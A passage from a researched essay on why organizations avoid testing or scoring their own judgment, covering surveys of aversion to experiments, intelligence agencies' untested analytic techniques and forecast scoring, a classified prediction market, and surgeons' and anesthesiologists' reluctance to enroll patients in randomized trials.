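Another team, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023), then tried to reproduce the result in seven studies, described in the Aarhus BSS university news article *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. An exact repeat of one of the original studies gave the original result. Six versions with changed wording, more ways to respond and participants from more countries showed no general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team had changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which change mattered. Some of the new measures did show aversion. Participants also rated several hospitals on six scales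 each, and some may have stopped paying attention. The exchange suggests that the aversion is real in the original stories but that small changes in presentation can remove it, so it is a poor guide to how the public would react to any particular trial.

### Clinicians during the pandemic

Nurses and doctors have more say over whether a hospital runs a trial than online volunteers do. Meyer and colleagues found that healthcare workers at Geisinger, a large Pennsylvania health system, objected to the checklist and drug experiments about as strongly as laypeople. In an earlier survey at the same organization, 98% of respondents agreed that evidence supports building research into everyday care.

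*Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study of 2,149 Geisinger clinicians and 2,909 laypeople, using data collected in the first year of COVID-19. Daily news about vaccine trials had not made people friendlier to experiments, though the researchers had thought it might. Depending on the scenario and the group, between 28% and 57% of people rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, while 6% to 35% rated it above both.

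Aversion to experiments varied with the subject. Laypeople and clinicians were both most averse to an experiment on mask rules. Neither group was averse to a trial comparing two kinds of vaccine, which 58% of the clinicians ranked as the best option. Laypeople showed no significant aversion to a trial of steroid drugs for COVID-19, but clinicians rated it about half a standard deviation below the drug policy they liked less. Vogt and colleagues suggest that clinicians knew more about treating the disease, or felt more urgency to give patients something.

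They also suggest that people accept a trial when they believe nobody knows the answer, as with a new vaccine, and resist one when they assume that experts know or should know. In Meyer and colleagues' studies, 9.5% of participants expressed some version of this assumption.

The clinicians all came from one health system. More than half were registered nurses, and only 15% were doctors. They were judging a hypothetical trial run by someone else. The stories did not mention consent, and Vogt and colleagues say that in separate work, stating that patients had consented reduced the aversion but did not remove it.

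### Approving of a trial and choosing one

Surveys about government policy have found more support for experiments. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 2,114 Dutch voters about proposals such as more monitoring of corporate tax evasion. Respondents rated adopting each proposal, rejecting it and testing it on a random group. A majority favored the experiment for five of the six proposals. Respondents rated the experiment below both alternatives in only 4% of evaluations.

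That figure is not directly comparable with Heck and colleagues' 22% to 46%. Adopting and rejecting a proposal are opposites, so most people dislike one of them, and an experiment has to be very unpopular to be rated even lower. In the American stories people liked both policies, so an experiment could more easily be rated below them. The Dutch survey also described the effects as uncertain in every case. But it compared a new policy with the current arrangement, which is closer to what most organizations would test.

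People may also choose experiments that they hesitate to approve of morally. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German program that gives poor households vouchers to replace old refrigerators. The options were a letter stressing what households would lose by not taking part, a reminder fixed inside the refrigerator, or an experiment comparing the two. Of the participants asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39% picked the experiment. Of those asked instead which option they would choose, or want an official to choose, more than 60% picked it.

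Chlond and colleagues then told 500 people that one randomly drawn vote would decide how the program treated 200 actual households. The experiment got 72% of the votes, even though this time participants could also choose to leave things as they were. Among 75 welfare officials and staff of the charity running the program, it got 67%.

Participants had a reason to want the information because they might later be invited to earn money by predicting how the households would behave, but raising the chance of an invitation from 10% to 90% made no significant difference. A more serious limit is that a reminder in a refrigerator is harmless. In the hypothetical part of the study, only 8% thought an experiment was the most moral option for genetic testing, and support was generally lower for subjects people found more morally charged.

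### Fear of the public and fear of the result

These ratings are most relevant to managers who worry about a backlash. The worry is sometimes justified. For example, Norwegian researchers had to abandon a trial of school reopening during the pandemic for lack of support. But managers may also overestimate the opposition. Dur and colleagues surveyed 126 Dutch politicians and found that on average they judged voters' enthusiasm for experiments correctly, although 23% thought voters opposed experiments. Politicians who learned that voters were keener than they had thought became keener themselves. The sample leaned to the left and probably toward people who like academic research, so politicians in general may be more worried than those surveyed.

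The ratings are much weaker evidence of why an organization would refuse to have its own judgment scored. In all the stories, someone tests a policy or a treatment, not how well the director or doctor makes decisions. The raters also had nothing to lose. Even the German officials were choosing between ways to reach households, and a bad result would not have shown that they were bad at their jobs.

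The finding that people judge an experiment by the option they rate lower may be more useful here. Suppose a member of the proposal committee rates its usual discussion a 5 and a scoring sheet a 2. She may then rate a trial of the two a 2 because she thinks half the applicants would get a worse hearing, even if she doesn't object to chance or fear for her position. Dutch voters behaved somewhat similarly, supporting an experiment most when they had no strong view of the proposal and least when they thought it very good or very bad. Professionals may respond the same way, since they usually have a strong view of their own methods.

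For *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) ran a large trial showing that a widely used program did not work, then told policymakers and a representative sample of Americans the result. The policymakers, who had expected too much of the program, lowered their opinion of it but also wanted fewer experiments afterward. The public still supported experiments but thought the institutions running the program less competent and less honest. Explaining the value of learning from surprising results restored only part of the lost trust.

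## Intelligence analysis: methods and forecasts that went unscored

Intelligence agencies have adopted methods without testing them first, and they have rarely counted how often their forecasts come true. Fear of a public outcry can't explain much of this, because agencies can run tests in secret, and asking two analysts to study the same question by different methods harms nobody. Analysts also write a great many forecasts, and a good share of them can later be checked against events.

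### Methods adopted without a test

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction. A popular explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favor evidence for what one already believes. After that error and the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agencies began to promote *structured analytic techniques*, set procedures for working through a question on paper. The techniques became standard in training courses and handbooks.

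Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, concluded that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved analysis. They read a limited sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest, although some left their key assumptions unclear. This is weak evidence that the techniques help, because analysts who choose them may be more thorough anyway, and a report can cover many outcomes and still favor the wrong one.

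### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

One of the best-known techniques is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations or outcomes (the hypotheses), only one of which can be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. In each cell, rate how well that piece of evidence fits that hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
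4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis about equally well, since it can't help to choose among them.
5. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

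The fifth step of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is unusual because it counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. Analysts can nearly always find evidence that fits a hypothesis they favor, and the same evidence may fit its rivals too. Ignoring supporting evidence is supposed to prevent this bias, but it also discards information. For example, if five pieces of evidence fit hypothesis A very well and a sixth counts strongly against it, A scores −2. If the first five are neutral on hypothesis B and the sixth counts mildly against it, B scores −1. ACH then ranks B as more likely, although five of the six pieces favor A.

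The US government's 2009 primer on analytic techniques called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) highly effective for large amounts of data, but cited no evidence. The few experiments published by then had each tested no more than 27 people.

### A test on fifty analysts

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a randomized experiment at a British intelligence organization. The participants were 50 analysts on a regular training course, who averaged 14 months' experience. Half were randomly assigned to a half-day of ACH training before the test, and the other half took the same training afterward.

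The test was a puzzle about an invented region with four tribes. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The government had captured a man, and the analysts had to judge which tribe he belonged to. They had twelve facts about him, such as which languages he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

Real intelligence questions seldom have an exact answer, but this one did. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

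$$P(\text{tribe} \mid \text{facts}) \propto \text{tribe's share of the population} \times P(\text{facts} \mid \text{tribe}).$$

If the facts are independent of one another within each tribe, the man has a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% of being Dengo, 15% of being Bango and 8% of being Acanda. Judging by these figures, the twelve facts fit the Acanda about as well as the Conda. The Conda are almost six times as likely because there are six times as many of them. The tribes' population shares are *base rates*, or how common each possibility is before considering the evidence, and ACH has no step for using them.

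| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Rated all the evidence by a consistent rule | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Picked the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some totals are below 25 because the researchers could not judge every analyst's notes on every point. An analyst who guessed would have had a one-in-four chance of picking the right tribe, so neither group did well.

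The experiment was too small to show that ACH is useless. By the formula in the first section, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the training raised the share of correct answers from 33% to about 72%. The experiment gives stronger evidence that trained analysts mostly did not follow the method. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH prescribes, while nineteen added up the evidence on both sides. The British defense ministry's own handbook also departs from ACH by telling analysts to add up scores for how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis.

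A defender of ACH could say that half a day of training is too little, or that its grid is most useful when the evidence is plentiful and confusing, which it wasn't here. Dhami and colleagues expect that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem won't help with a messy one either. Testing whether ACH helps with messy problems would take realistic cases with known answers.

The experiment relied on a training course that existed for other reasons, and the researchers had to stop at 50 analysts because the organization changed its training. This doesn't look like a refusal, since the organization's own trainers recruited the participants and taught the method, and the British government helped pay for the research. The evidence fits the explanation that testing is nobody's job better than it fits self-protection, although the experiment could have discredited only a technique, not the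 organization's real conclusions.

### Correcting judgments afterward

The same analysts gave a percentage chance for each of the four tribes. These should add up to 100%, but the average total was 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained one. The researchers changed each analyst's figures as little as possible so that they totaled 100%. For example, chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, and taking five points off each gives 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

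The correction cut the average error, measured against the correct percentages, from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all fifty analysts cut it to 9, and most of that further gain came from combining just two or three people. Part of the improvement is arithmetic, since the correction also cut the error of randomly generated numbers from 33 points to 21. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the right order, which it did not do for random numbers.

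An agency could make these corrections without training anyone or changing how analysts think, but its analysts would have to write down numerical probabilities. Agencies have traditionally kept these out of their reports for fear that readers would think them more scientific than they are.

### Early attempts to keep score

Intelligence agencies have tried to score their forecasts. Riehle (2025), who spent more than thirty years in the US government, mostly in counterintelligence, recounts several attempts in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect." The reviewers admitted that the committee had sometimes hedged enough to allow itself a wide margin of error. They also noted that it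 had completely missed the Berlin Blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South, failures that a count of written assessments could not reveal.

The US Office of National Estimates began similar studies in 1955. Sherman Kent, who headed the office, thought no question was more legitimate than how often its estimates were right, but he called it "almost impossible to answer." His deputy, Abbot Smith, tried to calculate a batting average and gave up. Often nobody could find out what a foreign government had decided, or tell whether a long-term forecast would still come true. Because Kent and Smith had tried to measure accuracy, they had better grounds than most organizations for calling it almost impossible.

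### Auditing the steps

The reforms after Iraq produced Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysis issued in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies, uses these standards to audit the analytic process each year. Its staff draw a random sample of reports, and two graders independently score each one from 0 to 3 on standards such as describing the quality of the sources, explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. They then agree on a score, and a third person reviews it.

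One of the nine standards calls for accurate judgments. According to Riehle, the graders leave it out because accuracy is so hard to determine. In 2010 a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the agency's grades were steadily improving, but those grades did not measure whether its forecasts were becoming more accurate.

An agency that checks how its staff reached a conclusion but not whether it was right is behaving as Meyer and Rowan would predict. The same office has checked accuracy when asked, however. A declassified 2016 report rated 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future as accurate, against about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. It also classed 45% of all judgments as unclear. So the office has the staff and the random sample to score accuracy every year, and its main obstacle is that analysts write so many judgments too unclear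 to score.

### The argument for keeping score

*Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) answers the usual objections to scoring intelligence forecasts. The first is that a probabilistic forecast can't be right or wrong. If an analyst calls a coup unlikely and it happens, she may just have been unlucky. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that one forecast proves little, but a hundred forecasts show whether "unlikely" events happen less often than "likely" ones. They distinguish *calibration*, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, from *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" every day in a place where it rains one day in ten has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

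Others object that every intelligence question is unique. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that scoring measures the analyst, so the questions don't have to repeat. If they did repeat, an agency could estimate the probabilities from past results and would hardly need an analyst's judgment.

A fair scoring method also exists. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. An analyst can't improve her expected score by misreporting her beliefs. If she thinks the probability is $p$ but reports $q$, she should expect a score of

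$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. The remaining term, $p(1-p)$, depends on how predictable the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.07 for drawing an ace from a full deck. For this reason Friedman and Zeckhauser would compare only analysts who work on similar topics, as a hospital would not compare the survival rates of heart surgeons and orthopedists.

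Analysts don't need to put numbers in their reports for their forecasts to be scored. The agencies already use a fixed scale of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain," and a scorer could check how often the events given each phrase occur. Smith had warned that scoring almost twenty years of estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people each judging one a day could keep up. With 250 working days a year it would take about five people, still a tiny staff for an intelligence service.

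They add that scoring could protect the agencies. Congress and the press judge them by a few notorious failures, and an agency that keeps no record of its successes has no good reply. Scores would also let managers learn which techniques and layers of review produce more accurate reports. A randomized trial of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on real work would need scores too, to compare the accuracy of reports written with and without it.

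### The case against it

The most serious objection to scoring intelligence forecasts is that a warning can prevent the event it predicts. Forecasts usually prove right or wrong whatever their readers do, as the first section noted, but intelligence forecasts are often meant to make readers act. Suppose one analyst gives a 70% chance of a terrorist attack and another gives 10%. The government believes the first and raises its defenses, and the attackers give up. The first analyst scores 0.49 and the second 0.01, where lower is better, so the analyst whose warning worked gets the worse score. Riehle describes the commander of Estonia's armed forces telling his chief of intelligence that failure was part of the job description. If the chief warned of a war and mobilization deterred it, he would look like an alarmist, and if he gave no warning and war came, he would have failed.

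A scorer could leave out forecasts of events that the government tried to prevent, but those include many of the forecasts that matter most. The analysts' scores would then depend on less important questions, and they might put more effort into those.

Analysts can also improve their scores by choosing what to forecast. Riehle notes that missile ranges and population trends are easier to predict, and easier to check later, than a leader's decisions. Stephen Marrin, a scholar whose work Riehle builds on, argued that if the CIA had written that Iraq "probably" had weapons of mass destruction, nobody could say whether it had been accurate. That is true of a single qualified statement, but the accuracy of a hundred can be assessed by counting how many proved correct.

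Policymakers also need more than accurate forecasts. In October 1990 an American estimate correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break apart within about a year and that ethnic violence would follow. An agency that rewarded only accuracy would have counted the estimate as a success, but it had almost no effect on policy. Senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, two of them considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia, and the estimate concluded that the United States could do little.

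These objections are good reasons not to rank analysts by one number, but weaker reasons to score nothing, since many estimates concern existing facts, or events that the government receiving them can't much affect. Riehle himself thinks agencies should use accuracy alongside grades for method and evidence of influence, though all three are imperfect.

### The classified prediction market

In 2010 the American agencies launched, on their classified network, a prediction market in which every forecast got a score. Two offices started it: the one that runs the process audits and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) tells the market's history. Friedman is the same scholar who had argued for scoring.

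Participants traded shares in events, using points instead of money. For example, a share might be worth one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. A price of 0.60 would then imply about a 60% chance of a test. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts. One person involved estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times while it existed.

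No office would take permanent charge of the prediction market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the most formal joint estimates, ran it for a while and then gave it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research mission, and the funding ended in 2020.

IARPA also paid for a public forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. Several research teams competed to get the most accurate predictions from volunteers, who stated probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to those with the best records. Its forecasts were also more accurate than the classified market's, though the two collected forecasts differently. The agencies circulated the project's training material, but no one Samotin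 and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasting polls in finished reports.

### Whether the market beat the reports

The agencies had no scores for ordinary reports that could be compared with the market's. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner drew 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports and posted them on the market as questions. Five experienced analysts who took no part in the market then read the reports and estimated what probability each report implied. IARPA funded the work, and Lehner later joined its staff.

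The market's probabilities were off by 0.30 on average and the reports' implied probabilities by 0.42. Both overestimated how often events would occur. Of 22 events that the reports seemed to rate at around even odds, only two occurred. The market's questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so its traders had access to later news. But the market's advantage in accuracy was smaller after longer delays, which suggests that later news was not the main cause.

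Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found a problem in the same data. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report.

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
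| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before reading the reports, five people working alone did as well as a market with thousands of members. After reading them, they did slightly better, although that difference could be due to chance. Mandel argued that the readers could not set aside their own opinions when they guessed at a report's meaning, so the study had in effect compared the market with five other analysts performing an awkward task.

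The two researchers replied that forecasts of the same events are bound to resemble one another. Readers' interpretations had an average correlation of 0.43 with their own forecasts and 0.26 with a different reader's forecasts. The second correlation can't come from a reader's personal bias. They estimated that bias explained only about 12% of the variation in the interpretations. They also said that they had measured the reports as readers understood them, which is how policymakers encounter them.

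That defense has some merit. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one person answered, readers' interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. A policymaker reading such a report can't know what probability its authors had in mind, if they had one. But the study can't show that a market predicts better than the analysts who write the reports, because nobody asked the analysts for a probability. The reports also seem to have contained useful information beyond their forecasts. In 32 of the 37 cases where a reader's forecast moved away from what a report seemed to predict, the forecast became more accurate.

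Mandel proposed a simpler comparison, in which analysts working in the usual way would answer the same precise questions used in the market. He thought this would be easy in principle, but that agencies rarely allowed it.

### Why so few reports cited the market

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials about the market and the tournament in 2021 and 2022. They had held posts from regional analyst to national security advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. Most gave more than one reason why the forecasts had gone unused:

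| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Doubts about the forecasts' accuracy, or ignorance of it | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Methods that users could not follow | 8% |

The first category combines two explanations that this report has kept apart. Some interviewees said that no office had the task of bringing new methods into use. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one said. Others thought the market threatened people because it gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's and could create a record of who had been wrong. The 60% figure does not show how many people had each reason in mind, so it is unclear whether neglect or self-protection mattered more.

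Lack of interest may be a sensible reason. One interviewee argued that most major decisions don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or a 40% chance. Another said that policymakers struggled to use a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the market didn't supply. Samotin and colleagues respond that fine differences in probability can change national security professionals' decisions in experiments. Many of the interviewees who mentioned lack of interest thought that a request for the forecasts from one powerful official would have overcome it.

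Some analysts also seem not to have known that the market was useful. One who never used it said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." He had assumed its users were bored people without a proper job. The comparison with ordinary reports appeared only in 2018, two years before the market closed.

The sample was small and probably friendlier to the market than most analysts were. The researchers mainly contacted people they knew from forecasting projects or earlier research, some of whom suggested colleagues, so an analyst who thought the idea was foolish was less likely to be included. The main question was how to get new forecasting programs past the research stage, which invited answers about budgets and sponsors more than objections to the idea itself. The results are best read as informed opinions about one tool that the agencies neglected, and they don't directly explain why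 the agencies leave their own reports unscored.

### A Canadian division that let researchers score it

One intelligence unit did have its ordinary forecasts scored. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat and published the results in 2014. They converted the analysts' statements of likelihood into numbers on a nine-point scale, and two experts from outside the secretariat judged what had happened. Riehle reports that 7% of the time the division wrongly predicted that something would happen, and 5% of the time it wrongly predicted that something wouldn't.

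The analysts' main fault was too little confidence, especially on the forecasts that mattered most to policy. Readers can easily correct for this by treating the division's "likely" as somewhat stronger than it sounds. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but warned against comparing the Canadians' good results with the poor ones in earlier research on experts, since the kinds of forecasts may have differed. Stastny and Lehner suspected that their 99 questions were unusually hard, which may explain why the American reports looked so much worse than the Canadian ones.

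Many of the division's forecasts still could not be scored. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 1,943 of 2,897 (67%) as usable, while Riehle says that 80% were clear enough to judge. By either count, most could be scored, and the researchers could learn from those without deciding what to do about the rest.

Neither account explains why the division agreed, but the circumstances suggest some reasons. Mandel worked for the research branch of Canada's defense department, so the study was part of a government employee's job. It needed the cooperation of only one division, whereas the American market needed a sponsor who could act across many agencies. Outside experts also judged the outcomes, so the analysts did not grade their own work.

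The division may also have expected to do well. A unit that doubts its record has more reason to decline scoring, and embarrassing results might have stayed classified. The Canadian figures show that scoring ordinary intelligence reports is practical, but they are therefore a poor guide to other agencies' accuracy.

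## Medicine: doctors asked to let chance choose

Doctors have much more experience with randomized trials than intelligence analysts do. They have run them since the 1940s and test their treatments more than any other profession. But many of those trials compare drugs, which the law requires companies to test. Surgeons test operations less often, and doctors have seldom tested their own decisions about whom to treat, enroll in a trial or train.

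### How drug trials became compulsory

From 1938, American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver was already trying to tighten the rules when the public learned in 1962 that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed his amendments that October. Although the scandal was about safety, the main change was that companies now had to supply "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked as they claimed. The law did not mention randomization, and regulators still accept some other designs, but the randomized trial became the usual way to comply.

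The rule also covered drugs already on sale. Expert panels reviewed those that the Food and Drug Administration had approved on safety alone, and by 1984 the agency had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing them for years. Some manufacturers offered those doctors' experience as evidence, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1973, writing that "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous."

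No equivalent rule covers the rest of medicine. A surgeon can introduce a new operation without a trial. Since 1976 makers of the riskiest medical devices have had to supply evidence, but most devices reach the market because they resemble an older one. Hospitals do not have to test how their doctors reach a diagnosis, and medical schools do not have to test how they pick students.

*Perceived barriers to randomised controlled trials in breast reconstruction* (Davies, Mills and colleagues, 2020) describes how surgeons widely adopted meshes that let them insert a breast implant in one operation instead of two, with little good evidence that this was safe or effective. A Dutch randomized trial then found more complications after the single operation, while a second trial found no difference.

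The contrast between drugs and operations supports the explanation that testing is nobody's job. A company can't sell a drug without trials, but nobody loses a license for leaving an operation untested. Surgeons may also be protecting themselves, because a failed trial of an operation reflects badly on those who perform it, whereas a failed drug trial embarrasses the manufacturer.

### Surgeons who joined a trial and held patients back

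In 1976 a North American research group began a trial of breast cancer surgery. It compared total mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, with segmental mastectomy, which removes only the tumor and some surrounding tissue and was done with or without radiation. An earlier trial by the same group had found total mastectomy as effective as radical mastectomy, a more drastic operation that also removes the chest muscles. The participating centers had agreed to enter eligible patients in the group's trials, but they entered so few in this one that it risked closing early.

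Taylor, Margolese and Soskolne (1984), in *Physicians' Reasons for Not Entering Eligible Patients in a Randomized Clinical Trial*, asked the 94 surgeons leading the work at each center why they were holding patients back. Of these, 97% replied. Those who had not entered every eligible patient gave the following reasons, often more than one:

| Reason | Share of surgeons who held patients back |
|---|---|
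| Concern that a randomized trial would affect the doctor–patient relationship | 73% |
| Difficulty with informed consent | 38% |
| Dislike of open discussions involving uncertainty | 22% |
| Conflict between the roles of scientist and clinician | 18% |
| Practical difficulty in following the procedures | 9% |
| Feeling personally responsible if one treatment turned out worse | 8% |

Most of the six reasons concern the conversation in which a surgeon has to tell a woman with cancer that nobody knows which operation is better and that chance will decide. None is simply that the surgeon knew which operation was better. A surgeon in *MIKROBE*, a recent feasibility study for a trial of surgery on infected artificial knees, described the same awkwardness when patients ask the surgeon to choose for them and the surgeon has to repeat, "I don't know which one's better."

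These were the surgeons most likely to cooperate, since they led the trial locally. The survey could not reach surgeons who had declined to join. It also relied on the surgeons' own explanations, and Abraham concluded in *A systematic review of reasons for nonentry of eligible patients* that the reasons clinicians perceive seem to differ from the real ones.

The trial survived, and after twenty years the cancer had reappeared elsewhere in the body in 22% to 26% of each group, with no significant difference between them, according to AAFP's *POEMs and Tips*, a digest for family doctors. On average, surgeons who had always removed the whole breast to stop the cancer from spreading had not prevented this any better than the smaller operation did. The trial's investigators concluded that the smaller operation followed by radiation was a sound alternative to mastectomy.

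### A divided profession with confident members

In *The recruitment of patients into clinical trials* (1995), the Toronto oncologist Ian Tannock describes a survey in which he and two colleagues asked specialists how they would want to be treated for early prostate cancer. About half chose surgery and half chose radiation. The profession as a whole didn't know which was better, yet only 30% of the specialists would have entered a trial comparing the two. After learning how evenly their colleagues had split, 58% said they would offer the trial to a patient.

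The specialists were more willing to enter a trial of two drug treatments for advanced kidney cancer, although none of them had chosen either treatment and doctors already knew that both did little good. More than half would have entered it themselves. Tannock concluded that trials of similar treatments are easy to run, while trials of radically different ones are more useful and much harder. Reconstruction surgeons showed the same preference in interviews for *Time to be BRAVE*. None would randomize patients between an implant and a flap of the patient's own tissue, but many could accept a comparison of two kinds of implant.

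Tannock also defended doctors who enroll few patients in trials, arguing that many trials aren't worth joining. He cited a review of 114 trials in advanced breast cancer, only three of which found longer survival on the new treatment. That is about as many as chance alone would produce, so a doctor who declines to enroll patients in such a trial may be judging it correctly.

Patients don't seem to be the main obstacle. In another survey that Tannock discusses, 42% of cancer patients said they would join a hypothetical trial, 48% were undecided and only 10% refused. How the doctor describes the trial is likely to influence undecided patients. *A simple technique to identify key recruitment issues in randomised controlled trials* describes a recorded consultation in which a patient repeatedly told her surgeon that she had no favorite treatment. The surgeon asked her to consider the trial only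 if she couldn't make up her mind, and suggested that she might find it too much bother.

Doctors may not notice how rarely they enter patients in trials. Taylor, Feldstein and colleagues (1994) found that cancer physicians overestimated the number of patients they entered by a factor of six. Of the physicians surveyed, 83% said that randomization and the need to follow a trial's protocol seriously challenged their ability to make decisions for individual patients.

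### Reconstruction surgeons and anesthesiologists

Davies and colleagues interviewed 31 professionals, 29 of them surgeons, about a possible trial of implant-based breast reconstruction. Most wanted better evidence and supported a trial. The minority who opposed it often worked in centers that performed the operation most. One surgeon refused to describe two positions for the implant as equally good, saying, "I know that it's not equal." Another admitted, "This is all anecdote and I know it's anecdote," but said it still shaped her opinion when a patient was sitting in front of her.

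Davies and colleagues attribute much of the opposition to a poor understanding of trials. Some surgeons did misunderstand them, including one who was happy to enroll patients as long as each patient chose her own operation, which would defeat the purpose of randomizing. But the interviewers gave too little credit to another objection, raised by participants who called surgery a handcraft in which results depend on who does the work. If a surgeon has done one operation five hundred times and the other ten times, a trial comparing that surgeon's results mostly measures the difference in experience. Researchers can get around this by randomizing patients between surgeons who each perform the operation they know best, though that requires enough of both kinds of surgeon in the same place.

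One surgeon came close to admitting that she was protecting herself when she laughed and said, "Someone else can do the dirty work." She valued the evidence but did not want to risk her own results, because losing an implant is a serious failure.

The anesthesiologists in a second interview study were less sure of themselves. They worked in hospitals taking part in a trial comparing spinal with general anesthesia for broken hips. Research staff found eligible patients and asked for their consent, but the anesthesiologist could veto randomization. The trial enrolled 1,600 patients, and anesthesiologists' vetoes kept out another 1,328. A team led by the anthropologist Justin Clapp interviewed 29 of the anesthesiologists and went through particular patients' records with them. The findings appear in IMPACT Collaboratory's *Study explores how clinicians approach patient enrollment in pragmatic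 randomized trials* (2023).

The doctors felt confident when they let randomization go ahead, though usually they had only satisfied themselves that both methods were safe for that patient and had not compared the two. They were uneasy when they refused. When a patient had dementia, they judged whether the patient would lie still for a spinal injection by comparing them with types they knew from experience, which they called "pleasantly demented" and "non-pleasantly demented." When a patient had multiple sclerosis, they worried that a spinal anesthetic might cause a relapse, though they knew the evidence was unclear. So a refusal may come from anxiety about harming a particular patient as well as from overconfidence.

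When the interviewers asked in general terms what made research difficult, the same doctors mentioned time pressure and phone calls from research assistants, but not the doubts about particular patients that they had described at length a few minutes before. A survey that asked only the general question would have missed those doubts, which is another reason to treat questionnaires like the one from 1984 with care.

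The hip fracture trial found that spinal anesthesia was no better than general anesthesia at preventing death or keeping patients able to walk. It didn't test whether anesthesiologists were right to veto some patients' enrollment. An anesthesiologist who decides against a spinal injection for a restless patient never learns whether it would have gone well, just as a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. So even a profession that has embraced randomized trials can fail to examine its judgment about who should enter them.

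### What a doctor owes the patient in the room

The moral objection to randomizing is that a doctor owes each patient their best judgment, and it applies even when the doctor only slightly prefers one treatment. An anesthesiologist in Clapp's study compared a neutral doctor to a financial adviser who lists five investments and declines to recommend any. A doctor could honestly say "I'm not sure," but a patient still wants to know which treatment the doctor leans toward.

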